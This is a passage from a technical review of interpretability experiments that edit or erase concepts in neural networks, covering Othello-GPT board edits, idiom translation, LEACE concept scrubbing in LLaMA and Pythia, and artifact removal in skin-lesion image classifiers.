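In Othello-GPT, each position can attend to itself and all earlier positions. The earlier positions still encode boards without the change, so Li and colleagues thought that an edit at one layer was unlikely to work. They repeated it instead:

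1. Run the network up to a starting layer and edit the last position.
2. Run the next layer on the result, and edit its output at the last position.
3. Continue to the final layer and read off the predicted moves.

They tested this on 1,000 boards that legal play can produce and 1,000 that it can't. For an edited board with $N$ legal moves, they took the network's top $N$ predictions and counted as errors the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Editing five layers, starting at layer 4, gave an average of 0.12 errors on the reachable boards and 0.06 on the unreachable ones. Without editing, the averages were 2.68 and 2.59.

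In an appendix, Li and colleagues trace one edit through the layers of Othello-GPT. The edit at layer 5 turned the disc on tile C4 black, but the probe at layer 6 decoded the old colour again. When they repeated the edit at later layers, the disc stayed black.

The earlier positions are a plausible source of the old colour, but this experiment does not isolate them. The edit moves the activations only far enough to change one probe's output, so the last position could still contain the old colour in a form that this probe does not use. The next layer could then re-derive the colour from that position.

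Starting earlier or later than layer 4 gave worse results. Li and colleagues suggest that the shallow layers do not yet represent the board reliably, so editing them does damage. If the edits start too late, the probe reports the new board, but too few layers remain to work out which moves it allows. (The appendix calls layer 5 the best starting point and gives an error of 0.22 for it, which doesn't match the main results.)

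### Othello edits at a single layer

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) later described a simpler way to edit the board. It used linear probes trained to predict whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes were over 99% accurate in the later layers, whereas linear probes for black and white reached only about 75%. Whether a disc is black depends on the combination of whose disc it is and which colour is about to move. This is the same kind of product as $zs$ in the small network, which no linear probe can compute from $z$ and $s$.

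Nanda and colleagues then changed a tile by adding the probe's direction for the new state to the residual stream at every layer. Errors averaged 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner and 0.02 when they made an occupied tile empty, compared with about 2.7 without intervention. They call the second edit "erasing", but like the first, it replaces one value with another.

The simpler edit still had to cover several layers before the predictions changed. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the residual stream may still contain information from earlier layers, or that later components may compensate, as in the Hydra effect. In a blog post about the same discovery, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes a hint of such compensation. The final MLP seemed to lower one move's logit, and lowered it less after an intervention elsewhere.

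The post also reports some success with editing a single layer, based on a handful of examples rather than a benchmark. Nanda reversed a tile's coordinate after layer 4 only, and newly legal moves became much more likely. However, the size of the edit needed tuning, one game required an edit at layer 3 instead, and the newly legal moves tended to remain less likely than other legal moves.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, tested single-layer edits more systematically. They took a game with two possible next moves, played the second, and edited one layer's activations to match the board the first move would have produced. They measured success by how closely the logits resembled those after the first move, averaged over 50 games. The edit worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no apparent effect at the last two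 layers, although linear probes there read 99.5% of tiles correctly.

Editing one layer can therefore be enough to shift the predictions, but neither study shows that a single edit works as well as repeated edits. Hazineh and colleagues compared whole sets of logits, so their results aren't comparable to the error counts above. Their task was also probably easier. The two games in each test differ only in the last move, so the activations at all earlier positions are identical and can't distinguish the two boards. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the earlier moves contradict the edited board.

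Hazineh and colleagues' findings may also help explain why the old colour stopped returning in later layers. In their eight-layer model, heads that attend to one player's past moves made up about 87% of the heads in layer 6, but only 22% in layer 7. If Othello-GPT is similar, its last layers collect much less information about the board from earlier positions.

### Idioms translated word for word

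The meaning of an idiom such as "kick the bucket" doesn't follow from its words, so a good translation usually paraphrases it. In *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022) studied transformers that translate from English into seven European languages. In each model, a six-layer encoder processes the English sentence and a decoder produces the translation. The researchers counted a translation as literal if it translated one of the idiom's key words literally. By this measure, the models translated 76 to 82% of idioms used figuratively in a literal way and paraphrased the rest.

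Dankers and colleagues tried to make the model translate literally the idioms it would otherwise paraphrase. They used INLP with 50 classifiers to remove the information that distinguishes idioms the model will paraphrase from those it will translate literally. They edited only the idiom's tokens, at encoder layers 0 to 4. For example, the Dutch model had translated "we don't see eye to eye" with a phrase meaning "we don't agree with each other". After the edit, it translated the sentence word for word.

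The edit turned an average of 27% (Swedish) to 40% (Spanish) of each idiom's paraphrases into literal translations. The rest of the sentence usually changed little. Translations that became literal scored 68 to 78 on BLEU against the original translation, where identical texts score 100. INLP at several layers had turned BERT's output into gibberish, but these edits affected only a few tokens per sentence.

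Much of the effect was not specific to the erased concept. As a baseline, Dankers and colleagues used INLP to remove information about how common the idiom's words are.

| Language | Paraphrasing removed | Word frequency removed |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 36% | 34% |
| German | 33% | 33% |
| Swedish | 27% | 27% |
| Danish | 32% | 27% |
| French | 37% | 30% |
| Italian | 39% | 34% |
| Spanish | 40% | 30% |

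They conclude that idiomatic translations are brittle, so removing information makes the models translate literally instead. The frequency of an idiom's words may also help predict whether the model will paraphrase it, in which case the two edits would overlap. But the German and Swedish results give no reason to attribute the change to the intended concept.

Dankers and colleagues chose which layers to edit by comparing combinations on a separate set of idioms. The best combinations varied between languages, but editing lower layers generally worked best, and including the sixth layer made the edit considerably less successful. They note that higher layers might recover what an edit removes from lower ones, which is a reason to edit several layers but doesn't explain why including the sixth had this effect. Perhaps the decoder needs the encoder's final vectors to translate a word literally.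 They found that the decoder attends less to an idiom's nouns when it paraphrases, so damaging those vectors might hinder a literal translation more than a paraphrase.

Most paraphrases remained after the edit. Dankers and colleagues infer that the models encode figurative meaning at least partly nonlinearly. Linear erasure can leave "kick" and "bucket" recognisable as words, and a later layer could then identify the combination again. The surrounding words could also provide clues that the expression is figurative. In the Dutch model, the edit made the idiom's tokens attend less to each other and interact more with this unedited context. But the study did not test whether the concept became readable again, so it can't show whether either process restored it.

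### Every layer or every position

The activations of a transformer form a grid, with a column for each token position and a row for each layer. Li and colleagues edited most of one column, and Dankers and colleagues edited part of several columns. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out that only a complete row, taken after the skip connections rejoin the stream, separates the earlier computation from the later one.

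A small example shows how editing a column differs from editing a row. Suppose an earlier position and the last position both hold +1 for a white disc, and an experimenter wants to change this to −1 for black. Each block adds 0.8 times the earlier position's value to the last position and leaves the earlier position unchanged.

| Edit | Last position after the edit | After one block | After two blocks |
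|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Last position, one layer | −1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Last position, every layer | −1 | −0.2, reset to −1 | −0.2, reset to −1 |
| Both positions, one layer | −1 | −1.8 | −2.6 |

If the experimenter edits the last position only once, the disc is white again after two blocks. Repeating the edit gives the right final value, but attention keeps bringing in the old colour. This problem is worse for erasure. If the experimenter set the last position to 0 instead of −1, attention would raise it to 0.8 in every block, and the MLP in that block could use the colour before the next edit.

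Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, describe an edit that works at a single layer. They trained an eight-layer transformer on ordinary Othello and on a version with scrambled names for the tiles, then found a rotation that maps the activations for ordinary games onto those for scrambled games. When they gave the model an ordinary game and rotated the residual stream at any one of layers 1 to 7, it predicted the next moves in the scrambled names almost perfectly. Without the rotation, it scored −2.9 on a scale where 1 is ideal and 0 is random guessing.

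Chawla and colleagues fitted the rotation on activations from all positions and presumably applied it to all of them, which would leave later layers no unrotated activations to read. Applying the rotation is also easier than changing one disc, because the rotated activations still describe a consistent game. When they changed individual tiles, they edited all eight layers. They leave open how well single-layer edits would work and whether later layers would compensate.

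An edit at one layer and one position can also work if the information has not yet spread. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, gave the 34-layer language model Gemma-3-4B-it prompts that ask for a country's capital. They replaced the activations at "Russia" with those at "Japan" from an otherwise identical prompt. The model answered "Tokyo" when they did this at any layer up to 21, but "Moscow" from layer 22 onwards, because later positions carried the information by then. Lasri and colleagues found a similar transfer in BERT, from the noun to the masked verb. In Othello, by contrast, the evidence about the board is spread over the whole list of moves from the start.

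Probes alone can't show which positions an edit has to cover. Zahedi and colleagues asked for the capital of the state or country that contains a given city. That state or country was equally readable at the city's name and at the position where the model answers. Replacing it at the city's name could redirect 92 to 98% of the answers, but the model did not use the copy at the answer position.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expect that editing a whole row of Othello-GPT's activations, covering every position, could have a strong effect, but nobody has yet devised such an edit. It is unclear what the edit should write at earlier positions, where the tile may have been empty or held the other colour. Even if the edit changed every board consistently, the activations would still contain the moves. Later layers could then compute the old board again, so the edit may need repeating at those layers.

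## Part of speech in LLaMA and Pythia, erased at every layer

If an experimenter erases a concept at only some positions, attention can bring it back from the others. Later layers can also compute it again, even if she erases it at every position in one layer. Concept scrubbing addresses both problems by erasing the concept at every position before every block. Belrose and colleagues used it to remove part of speech from seven language models with 160 million to 30 billion parameters. All seven then predicted text much worse, and three did worse than a predictor that ignores context.

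### Fitting the erasers in order

The simplest approach would be to run the unedited network once, fit a LEACE eraser to the input of each block, and then switch on all the erasers together. But every eraser changes the activations that later layers receive, so an eraser fitted on the unedited run may miss part of the concept. Concept scrubbing therefore fits the erasers one at a time:

1. Compute the embeddings of all tokens in a labelled sample. These are the input to block 1.
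2. Fit LEACE to these activations and their labels, store the eraser, and apply it.
3. Run block 1 on the erased activations to get the input to block 2.
4. Fit, store and apply an eraser for block 2, then run block 2. Continue in this way to the last block.

The scrubbed network can then process new text without labels, using the stored erasers.

Fitting a single eraser takes little compute, because LEACE needs only means and covariances. According to PyPI's *Least-Squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)*, the released code can update these batch by batch, without holding the whole sample in memory. For LLaMA 7B, whose residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token, the covariance matrix has about 17 million entries.

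Most of the computation goes into running the network. Belrose and colleagues stored every token's current activations so that each block had to run only once, which took up to 500 GB of memory or disk space. Without this storage, the network must be rerun from the embeddings for every eraser, so the computation grows with the square of the number of blocks. For LLaMA 7B, which has 32 blocks, fitting all the erasers takes 31 block runs with storage and $1 + 2 + \dots + 31 = 496$ without it.

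### A backup that stays silent until the first erasure

The small network with the ruler shows how an eraser fitted on the unedited run can fail. Add a fourth coordinate to its stream, initially zero, so that the stream is $(z, s, zs, 0)$. As before, let $u = s + zs$. The next block now writes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-u) - 1 - r_1$$

into the fourth coordinate, where $r_1$ is the first coordinate of the stream. The first three terms add up to $z$. In the unedited network $r_1$ is also $z$, so the block writes $z - z = 0$. Once an eraser has set $r_1$ to zero, the block writes $z$.

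| Stage | Both erasers fitted on the unedited run | Erasers fitted in order |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first eraser | $(z, s, zs, 0)$ | $(z, s, zs, 0)$ |
| After the first eraser | $(0, s, zs, 0)$ | $(0, s, zs, 0)$ |
| After the block | $(0, s, zs, z)$ | $(0, s, zs, z)$ |
| After the second eraser | $(0, s, zs, z)$ | $(0, s, zs, 0)$ |

In the unedited run, the fourth coordinate is always zero after the block. An eraser fitted on that run removes the ruler only from the first coordinate and leaves the fourth unchanged, so a linear probe can still detect the ruler without error. An eraser fitted with the first one already in place removes $z$ from the fourth coordinate.

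The backup can still restore $z$ if it is slightly active in the unedited run. Suppose the block subtracts $0.9r_1$ instead of $r_1$, so that it writes $0.1z$ in the unedited run and $z$ after the first erasure. An eraser fitted on the unedited run then removes only about 1% of the $z$ in the fourth coordinate.

Erasers fitted in order work only as a set. In the example, the second eraser has no effect on the unedited network because it acts on a coordinate that is empty there. If an engineer removes or changes one eraser, she has to refit all the later ones.

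If the erasers edit the stream itself, fitting them in order also gives a measure of re-derivation. Each eraser leaves the stream $r'$ with zero covariance with the concept, so any covariance that the next eraser finds must come from the block between them:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r' + f(r'),\, z) = \mathrm{Cov}(f(r'),\, z).$$

In the example this is $(0, 0, 0, 1)$. For a real network, these covariances would show which blocks bring the concept back in a linear form. *LEACE* does not report them, and they would not show this in its language-model experiments, because the erasers there edit each block's input and leave the stream unchanged.

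### Seven models without linear part of speech

Belrose and colleagues scrubbed three LLaMA models from Meta and four Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI. They used text from the Pile, Pythia's training data, for the Pythia models and text from RedPajama, a public reconstruction of LLaMA's training data, for the LLaMA models. For each family they fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens and tested the scrubbed models on another 4.2 million. Neither collection comes with part-of-speech tags, so they tagged the text automatically with the program spaCy.

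The experiment compared LEACE with two other edits. The first, a random control, projects out randomly chosen directions, as many as there are independent differences between the tag means. It uses the same directions at every layer and draws new ones for each batch of text. The second, *spectral attribute removal* (SAL), orthogonally projects out the directions along which the tag means differ. For a yes-or-no concept, this is the same as mean projection. Unlike LEACE, SAL doesn't use correlations to preserve unrelated information, and it sets the deleted coordinates to zero instead of keeping their average.

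The table gives prediction loss in bits per byte of text, and lower is better. A loss of 0.69 means that a program using the model's predictions could compress 1,000 bytes of text to 690 bits. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
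| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing random directions had little or no effect, while LEACE more than doubled the loss in every model. Belrose and colleagues call this strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information.

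The comparison leaves out INLP. The paper states that INLP can't be applied to several layers of a transformer without turning the output into gibberish, but it reports no experiment that shows this. As a general claim, this is wrong, because Dankers and colleagues applied INLP at several encoder layers and the idiom translations stayed largely intact. But they edited only the idiom's tokens and removed at most 50 directions, far fewer than INLP needed to erase part of speech in BERT. The claim may well be true of a larger edit at every token and layer.

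### How much of the loss comes from part of speech

Three of the four Pythia models did worse after LEACE than the predictor that uses only token frequencies. Loss of information alone can't explain this, because a model that had lost everything about the context could still use token frequencies and score 2.66. Pythia 6.9B scored 3.57, which requires giving too much probability to the wrong tokens.

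A rough calculation also suggests that the increase in loss is too large to come from part of speech alone. If the tags of earlier words help only by narrowing down the tag of the next token, then with 18 tags, as in the BERT experiment, they can lower the loss by at most $\log_2 18 \approx 4.2$ bits per token. That is roughly 1 bit per byte if a token is about four bytes long. But LEACE raised the loss by 1.04 bits per byte in LLaMA 7B, by 2.58 in Pythia 12B and by 2.93 in Pythia 6.9B. This isn't a strict limit, because tags could help in other ways, such as by showing which noun is the subject of a verb, but it makes the Pythia figures hard to attribute to grammar.

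An eraser can do harm even if it deletes no other information, because the later weights are fixed. Suppose a neuron activates for "dog" when a certain coordinate exceeds 2. "Dog" has a value of 3 on that coordinate, partly because all nouns have high values there. If the eraser lowers every noun by 1.5 to match the other tags, "dog" falls to 1.5 and the neuron stays off. Scrubbing repeats this kind of shift before every block, and each block also receives the errors of the earlier ones.

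The random control does not measure this damage well because it matches the number of directions but not how much the activations vary along them. In LLaMA 7B, 17 random directions out of 4,096 contain on average about 0.4% of the variance. The directions that separate nouns from verbs and punctuation probably contain far more. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a stricter control for LEACE in BERT, a random edit matched for energy as well as number of directions. Another option is to fit LEACE on shuffled labels. Chance correlations with shuffled labels tend to be largest along the directions in which the activations vary most, so this eraser removes more variance than one that uses random directions.

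SAL gives some idea of how large the damage can be. It removes the same linear information as LEACE, yet LLaMA 7B's loss was 3.24 bits per byte with SAL and 1.73 with LEACE. At least 1.5 bits per byte of SAL's effect therefore came from something other than making the tags unreadable to a linear probe. Belrose and colleagues conclude that SAL alone would have led them to overestimate the importance of part of speech. LEACE could also lead to an overestimate, though a smaller one. It makes the smallest possible change to the activations at each layer, but that change isn't necessarily the least harmful to the output.

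Some of the damage in the LEACE results may come from SAL. In early experiments, LEACE made activations at certain layers of some models grow until the output was no longer a number. SAL never did this, because an orthogonal projection can't lengthen a vector. Belrose and colleagues therefore blended the two erasers wherever LEACE would have increased the total variance, using just enough SAL to keep the variance constant. The blend still achieves linear erasure, since both matrices give zero when multiplied by $\Sigma_{XZ}$. In exact arithmetic, LEACE never increases the variance of the data it was fitted on, so rounding errors probably contributed to the problem. Belrose and colleagues don't list the models and layers that needed the blend.

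The LLaMA results are easier to reconcile with the paper's interpretation. All three scrubbed models stayed well below the frequency baseline of 2.90, so they still made good use of context. The increase in loss is still an imperfect measure of their reliance on part of speech, because damage inflates it and any nonlinear use of the tags would make it too small.

### What each block can still read

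The erasers act on each block's input immediately after normalisation. This order matters because normalisation can undo linear erasure. Suppose that after an erasure every verb is at $(1, 0)$, while half of the nouns are at $(1, \sqrt{3})$ and the other half at $(1, -\sqrt{3})$. Nouns and verbs have the same mean, so linear probes fail. But each noun has length 2 and each verb has length 1. Normalisation divides each vector by a fixed multiple of its length, so the first coordinate becomes 0.5 for every noun and 1 for every verb, up to a common factor. A linear probe can then separate them perfectly.

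With the eraser after normalisation, no linear probe can recover the tags from the input to the block's first weights. The same is true of the queries, keys and values taken separately, since each is a linear function of that input. But attention multiplies queries by keys, and the MLP is nonlinear, so a block can still compute a tag and use it before the next eraser, as in the small network.

The paper's description does not make clear whether the MLP has its own eraser. In a LLaMA block, attention writes to the stream before the MLP reads it through a second normalisation. If the only eraser came before attention, the MLP would read a stream that still contained the tags. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel on the same stream, so an eraser on the block's input could cover both. This difference might help explain why LLaMA 7B lost much less than Pythia 6.9B, which also has 32 blocks,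 but this is conjecture. The two families also differ in other ways, and according to PyPI, each needed its own implementation of scrubbing.

The output layer's input may also be unerased. The published algorithm fits no eraser for the last block's output, and neither the paper nor the description of the code mentions one before the unembedding matrix. Without one, the output layer receives a stream that still contains the original embedding. Elhage and colleagues explain that a model can use this direct path to learn which tokens tend to follow the current one. Knowing these pairs should allow better predictions than token frequencies alone. The three Pythia models did worse than the frequency baseline, and if this path was open, that is further evidence of damage.

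Belrose and colleagues measured only the prediction loss of the scrubbed models. They report no linear or nonlinear probes at any layer after scrubbing, so the experiment can't show how much information about part of speech the models recovered between erasers or still had at the end.

Even a linear probe can detect an erased concept when applied to only part of the data, because LEACE equalises the class means only over the whole dataset. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, image embeddings passed the standard checks after LEACE, but a probe could still detect the erased attribute among images with the same task label. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the paper reports 0.771 on one dataset and between 0.860 and 0.900 on another.

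The same could happen with part of speech. Nouns and verbs might have equal means over a whole corpus but different means among words that end in "-ing". A neuron that is active only for those words could then pass on the difference, making part of speech linearly readable again after the block.

### Scrubbing narrower concepts

Part of speech is a broad concept that matters for nearly every word. Belrose and colleagues called for tests that scrub much narrower concepts and measure behaviour to check whether the network changes as expected. Kumon and Yanaka (2025) report one such test in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*.

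The models were small transformers with three encoder and three decoder layers, trained from scratch to translate English into Japanese or into logical formulas. In the training sentences, a phrase such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". The test sentences attached such phrases to indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat", or to subjects, to test whether the models could combine familiar parts into structures they hadn't seen.

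The full translation model got 47.0% of the new indirect-object sentences exactly right. Kumon and Yanaka then searched for a subnetwork that did better, by training a mask that switches off some of the model's weights, and found one that scored 91.4%. They scrubbed either all information about phrase boundaries, all information about grammatical dependencies, or only the part that concerns one kind of modified phrase.

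When Kumon and Yanaka removed all phrase boundaries, the subnetwork's accuracy fell almost to zero in both tasks. Removing all dependencies had this effect only for logical formulas. Accuracy fell much less when they removed only the boundaries of modified indirect objects. A model that applied grammatical rules consistently should have failed without this information, so they conclude that the subnetwork also relies on a method that does not follow these rules.

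Re-derivation is another possible explanation. The narrow concept combines two broader ones, being modified and being an indirect object, and a later layer could combine them again. Suppose the stream holds $m$, $o$ and their product $mo$, where $m$ is 1 for a modified phrase, $o$ is 1 for an indirect object, and each is 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common and LEACE erases $mo$, the activations lie in a plane. The three combinations with $mo = 0$ form the corners of a triangle, and modified indirect objects lie at its centre, because erasure gives the classes $mo = 0$ and $mo = 1$ the same mean.

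No linear probe can do better than a constant guess here. But an MLP with three ReLU units can recover the concept if each unit is positive at one corner and zero at the other two and the centre. A phrase is a modified indirect object when all three units are zero. Scrubbing would erase the result before the next block, but the MLP could already have used $mo$ for other computations. Kumon and Yanaka's experiment can't distinguish this from a method that never needed the concept.

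They did check the erasure with a linear probe on the encoder's last layer. In all but two conditions, the probe labelled every word correctly in 0% of the test sentences. The maximum scores in those two were 9.7% and 1.3%. They infer that nonlinear traces have a negligible effect, but a linear probe can't show that. The measure is also strict, because a probe that labelled 60% of words correctly would get every word right in only about 0.6% of ten-word sentences if its errors were independent.

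The paper doesn't specify whether the probe was applied to the last layer's output before or after LEACE erased the concept from it. The test would be more informative about recovery if the probe was applied before erasure, because the last block could have restored the concept, whereas a probe applied just after erasure would be expected to fail. The highest probe score, 9.7%, came after removing all dependencies, which was also the edit that didn't bring translation accuracy close to zero. Incomplete erasure may therefore explain part of that result.

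Another result suggests that scrubbing did limited general damage in these models. A linear classifier could still translate the content words of a sentence one by one from the encoder's last layer. For the full model, its accuracy was 90.1% before scrubbing, 88.8% after phrase boundaries were scrubbed and 90.0% after dependencies were scrubbed. The largest drop, from 88.0% to 81.2%, was in a subnetwork trained for modified subjects. But the classifier was trained after the edit, so it could adapt to shifts that the decoder, whose weights were fixed, could not.

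The second finding is more convincing. Removing the boundaries of modified direct objects considerably improved the subnetworks' accuracy on modified subjects, especially for logical formulas, which random damage would be unlikely to do. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the subnetwork had overfitted to direct objects, the only place where modified phrases occurred in training.

### One direction at all 80 layers

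A simpler alternative to concept scrubbing is to find one direction and project it out of the residual stream at every layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) does this in an 80-layer language model to suppress a type of response it calls derailing. The direction is the difference between mean activations at layer 40, but if it were removed only there, later layers could write it back. Derailed responses fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 on one half of the data and from 23 to 5 on the other.

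The edit thus prevented most of the derailed responses but not all of them. One possible reason is that a fixed direction protects against less than a set of erasers fitted in order. The two groups of responses may differ along other directions at other layers. Even at layer 40 the erasure may be incomplete, because the edits at earlier layers change the activations from those used to fit the direction. A silent backup like the one in the small network could write the concept along a new direction, which no layer would remove. The behaviour could also depend on something else. Fitting a new probe at each layer of the edited model would help to separate these explanations.

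### The missing comparison with single-layer erasure

Scrubbing had a large effect in LLaMA and Pythia, while erasing part of speech at a single layer of BERT had only a mild effect until layer 8. This difference would be expected if later layers recover the tags after a single edit. But the two experiments used different kinds of model, data and measures of performance, and scrubbing also accumulates damage from many edits. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* covers narrower concepts in BERT. For example, after LEACE removed negation at layer 6, accuracy on a behavioural test fell from 59% to 45.7%. However, it reports results only for individual layers, with no scrubbed network for comparison. Kumon and Yanaka scrubbed every layer but did not test single-layer erasure.

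A direct comparison would edit the residual stream of one network to erase one concept. One version would use an eraser after block 1 only, another would use erasers fitted in order after every block, and a third would do the same as the second but with shuffled concept labels, to estimate the damage caused by editing itself. Linear and nonlinear probes would test each block's output for the concept before the next eraser acts. If the concept returned after the single erasure, and erasing it after every block harmed predictions much more than the shuffled version did, recovery would be a good explanation for the mild effect of single-layer edits. If the shuffled version harmed predictions just as much, the extra loss from erasing after every block would mostly be damage from repeated editing.

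## Artifacts and backgrounds in image classifiers

Researchers who edit image classifiers usually want to suppress an artifact without retraining the network, and the common methods edit a single layer. The artifact may still reach later layers, depending on which paths through the network and which parts of the image the edit covers. Each layer of a convolutional network represents the image as a grid of locations, with a list of numbers at each location (one per *channel*). Information about an artifact can spread across this grid, much as it spreads between token positions in a language model.

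### Projecting out an artifact direction

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* introduces an edit called *projective class artifact compensation* (P-ClArC):

1. Choose a layer and collect its activations for images of one class, some with the artifact and some without.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups, and scale its weight vector to length 1. Call the result $v$.
3. Compute $\mu^-$, the mean activation of the images without the artifact.
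4. From then on, replace the layer's activations $a$ with

$$h(a) = a - v\,v^{\top}(a - \mu^-).$$

Because $v^{\top}v = 1$, the edited activations satisfy $v^{\top}h(a) = v^{\top}\mu^-$ for every image. This is the average value along $v$ for artifact-free images. The later layers keep their old weights, so this value is safer than zero, which may never have occurred in training.

P-ClArC doesn't always achieve linear erasure, which requires images with and without the artifact to have the same mean activation. Suppose $t$ is 1 for photographs with a ruler and 0 for the others. The lighting $d$, which averages zero, affects two coordinates equally, so that $a = (t + d,\; d)$. The classifier subtracts the second coordinate from the first to cancel the lighting, which gives $v = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. The edit then produces

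$$h(a) = \left(\tfrac{t}{2} + d,\; \tfrac{t}{2} + d\right).$$

The means still differ by 0.5 in both coordinates, so a linear probe can partly detect the ruler. Projecting out the mean difference $(1, 0)$ instead would leave $(0, d)$, which contains no information about the ruler.

The formula also shows when the artifact can bypass the edit. VGG-16, the network in most of the paper's experiments, has no skip connections. The activations at any layer are its whole state, and everything the later layers receive has passed through $h$. In a residual network, the same is true of a stream edit, which acts after the skip connection has rejoined the block's output. With an output edit, which acts before that point, the stream along the artifact direction is

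$$v^{\top} r_i = v^{\top} r_{i-1} + v^{\top}\mu^-.$$

The last term is the same for every image, so any difference between images that $r_{i-1}$ already had along $v$ survives in full. ResNets, a widely used family of residual image classifiers, can alter this difference because they apply a ReLU to the sum, and some of their skip connections include a convolution that changes the number of channels.

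### Testing the edit on skin lesions

P-ClArC was tested on a VGG-16 network trained on images of skin lesions from the ISIC collection. Colourful band-aids appeared only beside melanocytic nevi, which are benign, so a network that relies on the band-aids could miss a cancer. Separate experiments edited the input, layer 4 and layer 10.

One test added the band-aid direction to the activations of every image. At layer 4, this raised the average probability of "melanocytic nevus" from 0.51 to 0.94, and P-ClArC brought it back to 0.52. This is weak evidence about real band-aids, because the projection removes anything added along $v$, whatever $v$ represents. The paper acknowledges this problem and also examines heatmaps that show which pixels influenced the prediction. Despite the near-perfect test result at layer 4, the direction there responded partly to the lesion itself, and the edit sometimes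 made the network rely less on the lesion. The direction at layer 10 picked out the band-aids much more precisely.

In a VGG-16 trained on ordinary photographs, the edit worked better at layer 4 for simple artifacts in a fixed place, such as a grey border, and at layer 10 for complex ones, such as a mannequin's head. An early layer represents simple artifacts most cleanly, but editing there leaves more later layers that could re-derive them. The paper did not test for re-derivation.

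### What remains after the projection

In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) measured how much three networks still relied on artifacts after P-ClArC. The artifacts were band-aids, skin markings and bright reflections in the ISIC photographs. They used directions based on the covariance between the activations and the artifact label, rather than classifier weights. For a yes-or-no artifact, such a direction is parallel to the mean difference, so it avoids the problem in the lighting example.

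Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the network's output score among the pixels, and the share that fell on the artifact served as the measure of reliance. A second test measured accuracy with a reflection pasted onto every test image.

| Network | Relevance of pasted reflection | After P-ClArC | Accuracy with reflection | After P-ClArC | Accuracy on clean images | After P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
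| VGG16 | 46.3% | 21.1% | 20.1% | 56.8% | 79.5% | 63.8% |
| ResNet18 | 23.9% | 19.0% | 50.1% | 45.1% | 83.3% | 61.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 22.2% | 19.4% | 57.9% | 51.7% | 85.3% | 51.5% |

Only VGG16 clearly benefited from the edit. For artifacts that occur naturally in the photographs, the share fell only slightly in all three networks, from 18.3% to 15.1% in VGG16, from 9.1% to 8.2% in ResNet18 and from 11.2% to 9.9% in EfficientNet-B0. Even a network that ignores the artifact can have a share above zero, because the same pixels can also show skin. But the accuracy figures for ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 confirm that the edit did not solve the problem.

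Later layers probably don't explain most of the artifact's remaining effect. Bareeva and colleagues placed the edit after the last convolutional layer. In ResNet18, only an average over locations and one linear layer follow the final block, and neither can turn a nonlinear trace of the artifact into a linear one. VGG16 has several nonlinear layers after the edit, yet it improved the most.

ResNet18's last convolutional layer lies inside its last residual block, so the paper's description fits both an output edit, which the artifact could bypass, and a stream edit, which it could not.

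A poorly fitting direction explains the results better. Bareeva and colleagues pasted reflections into images and compared the resulting change in activations with the direction they projected out. The average cosine similarity was 0.919 in VGG16, 0.617 in ResNet18 and 0.655 in EfficientNet-B0. If a change has cosine similarity $c$ with $v$, projecting out $v$ leaves a fraction $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$ of its length, which is about 39% in VGG16, 79% in ResNet18 and 76% in EfficientNet-B0. The edit left 46%, 79% and 87% of the original relevance. These figures roughly match, which suggests that much of the artifact was never in the removed direction, although they cover only three networks and the edit also projected out the directions for band-aids and skin markings. For those two artifacts, the same calculation leaves 79 to 91% of the change's length.

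This failure differs from re-derivation and bypass. The mean difference describes how the artifact changes activations on average, but a reflection changes each image somewhat differently. Equalising the means therefore does not stop the artifact from altering the prediction for a particular image.

### The cost to images without the artifact

Removing more directions might catch more of the artifact, but P-ClArC already did a lot of damage when it removed three. The method assumes that images without the artifact hardly vary along $v$, but Bareeva and colleagues found that they vary considerably. For example, pale skin and white patches activated the reflection direction, so the edit altered the network's representations of lesions that had no reflection.

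The damage was much worse in a test with computer-generated birds, in which ten background objects appeared only with one of ten species. Projecting out all ten directions reduced ResNet18's accuracy on clean images from 93.3% to 3.6%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

Their alternative, *reactive class artifact compensation* (R-ClArC), applies the same projection only under certain conditions. One version applies it only if a linear classifier detects the artifact in the image and the network has predicted a class that the artifact accompanies. Accuracy on clean ISIC images then stayed within one percentage point of the original in all three networks. In the bird test, ResNet18 kept its original accuracy of 93.3%.

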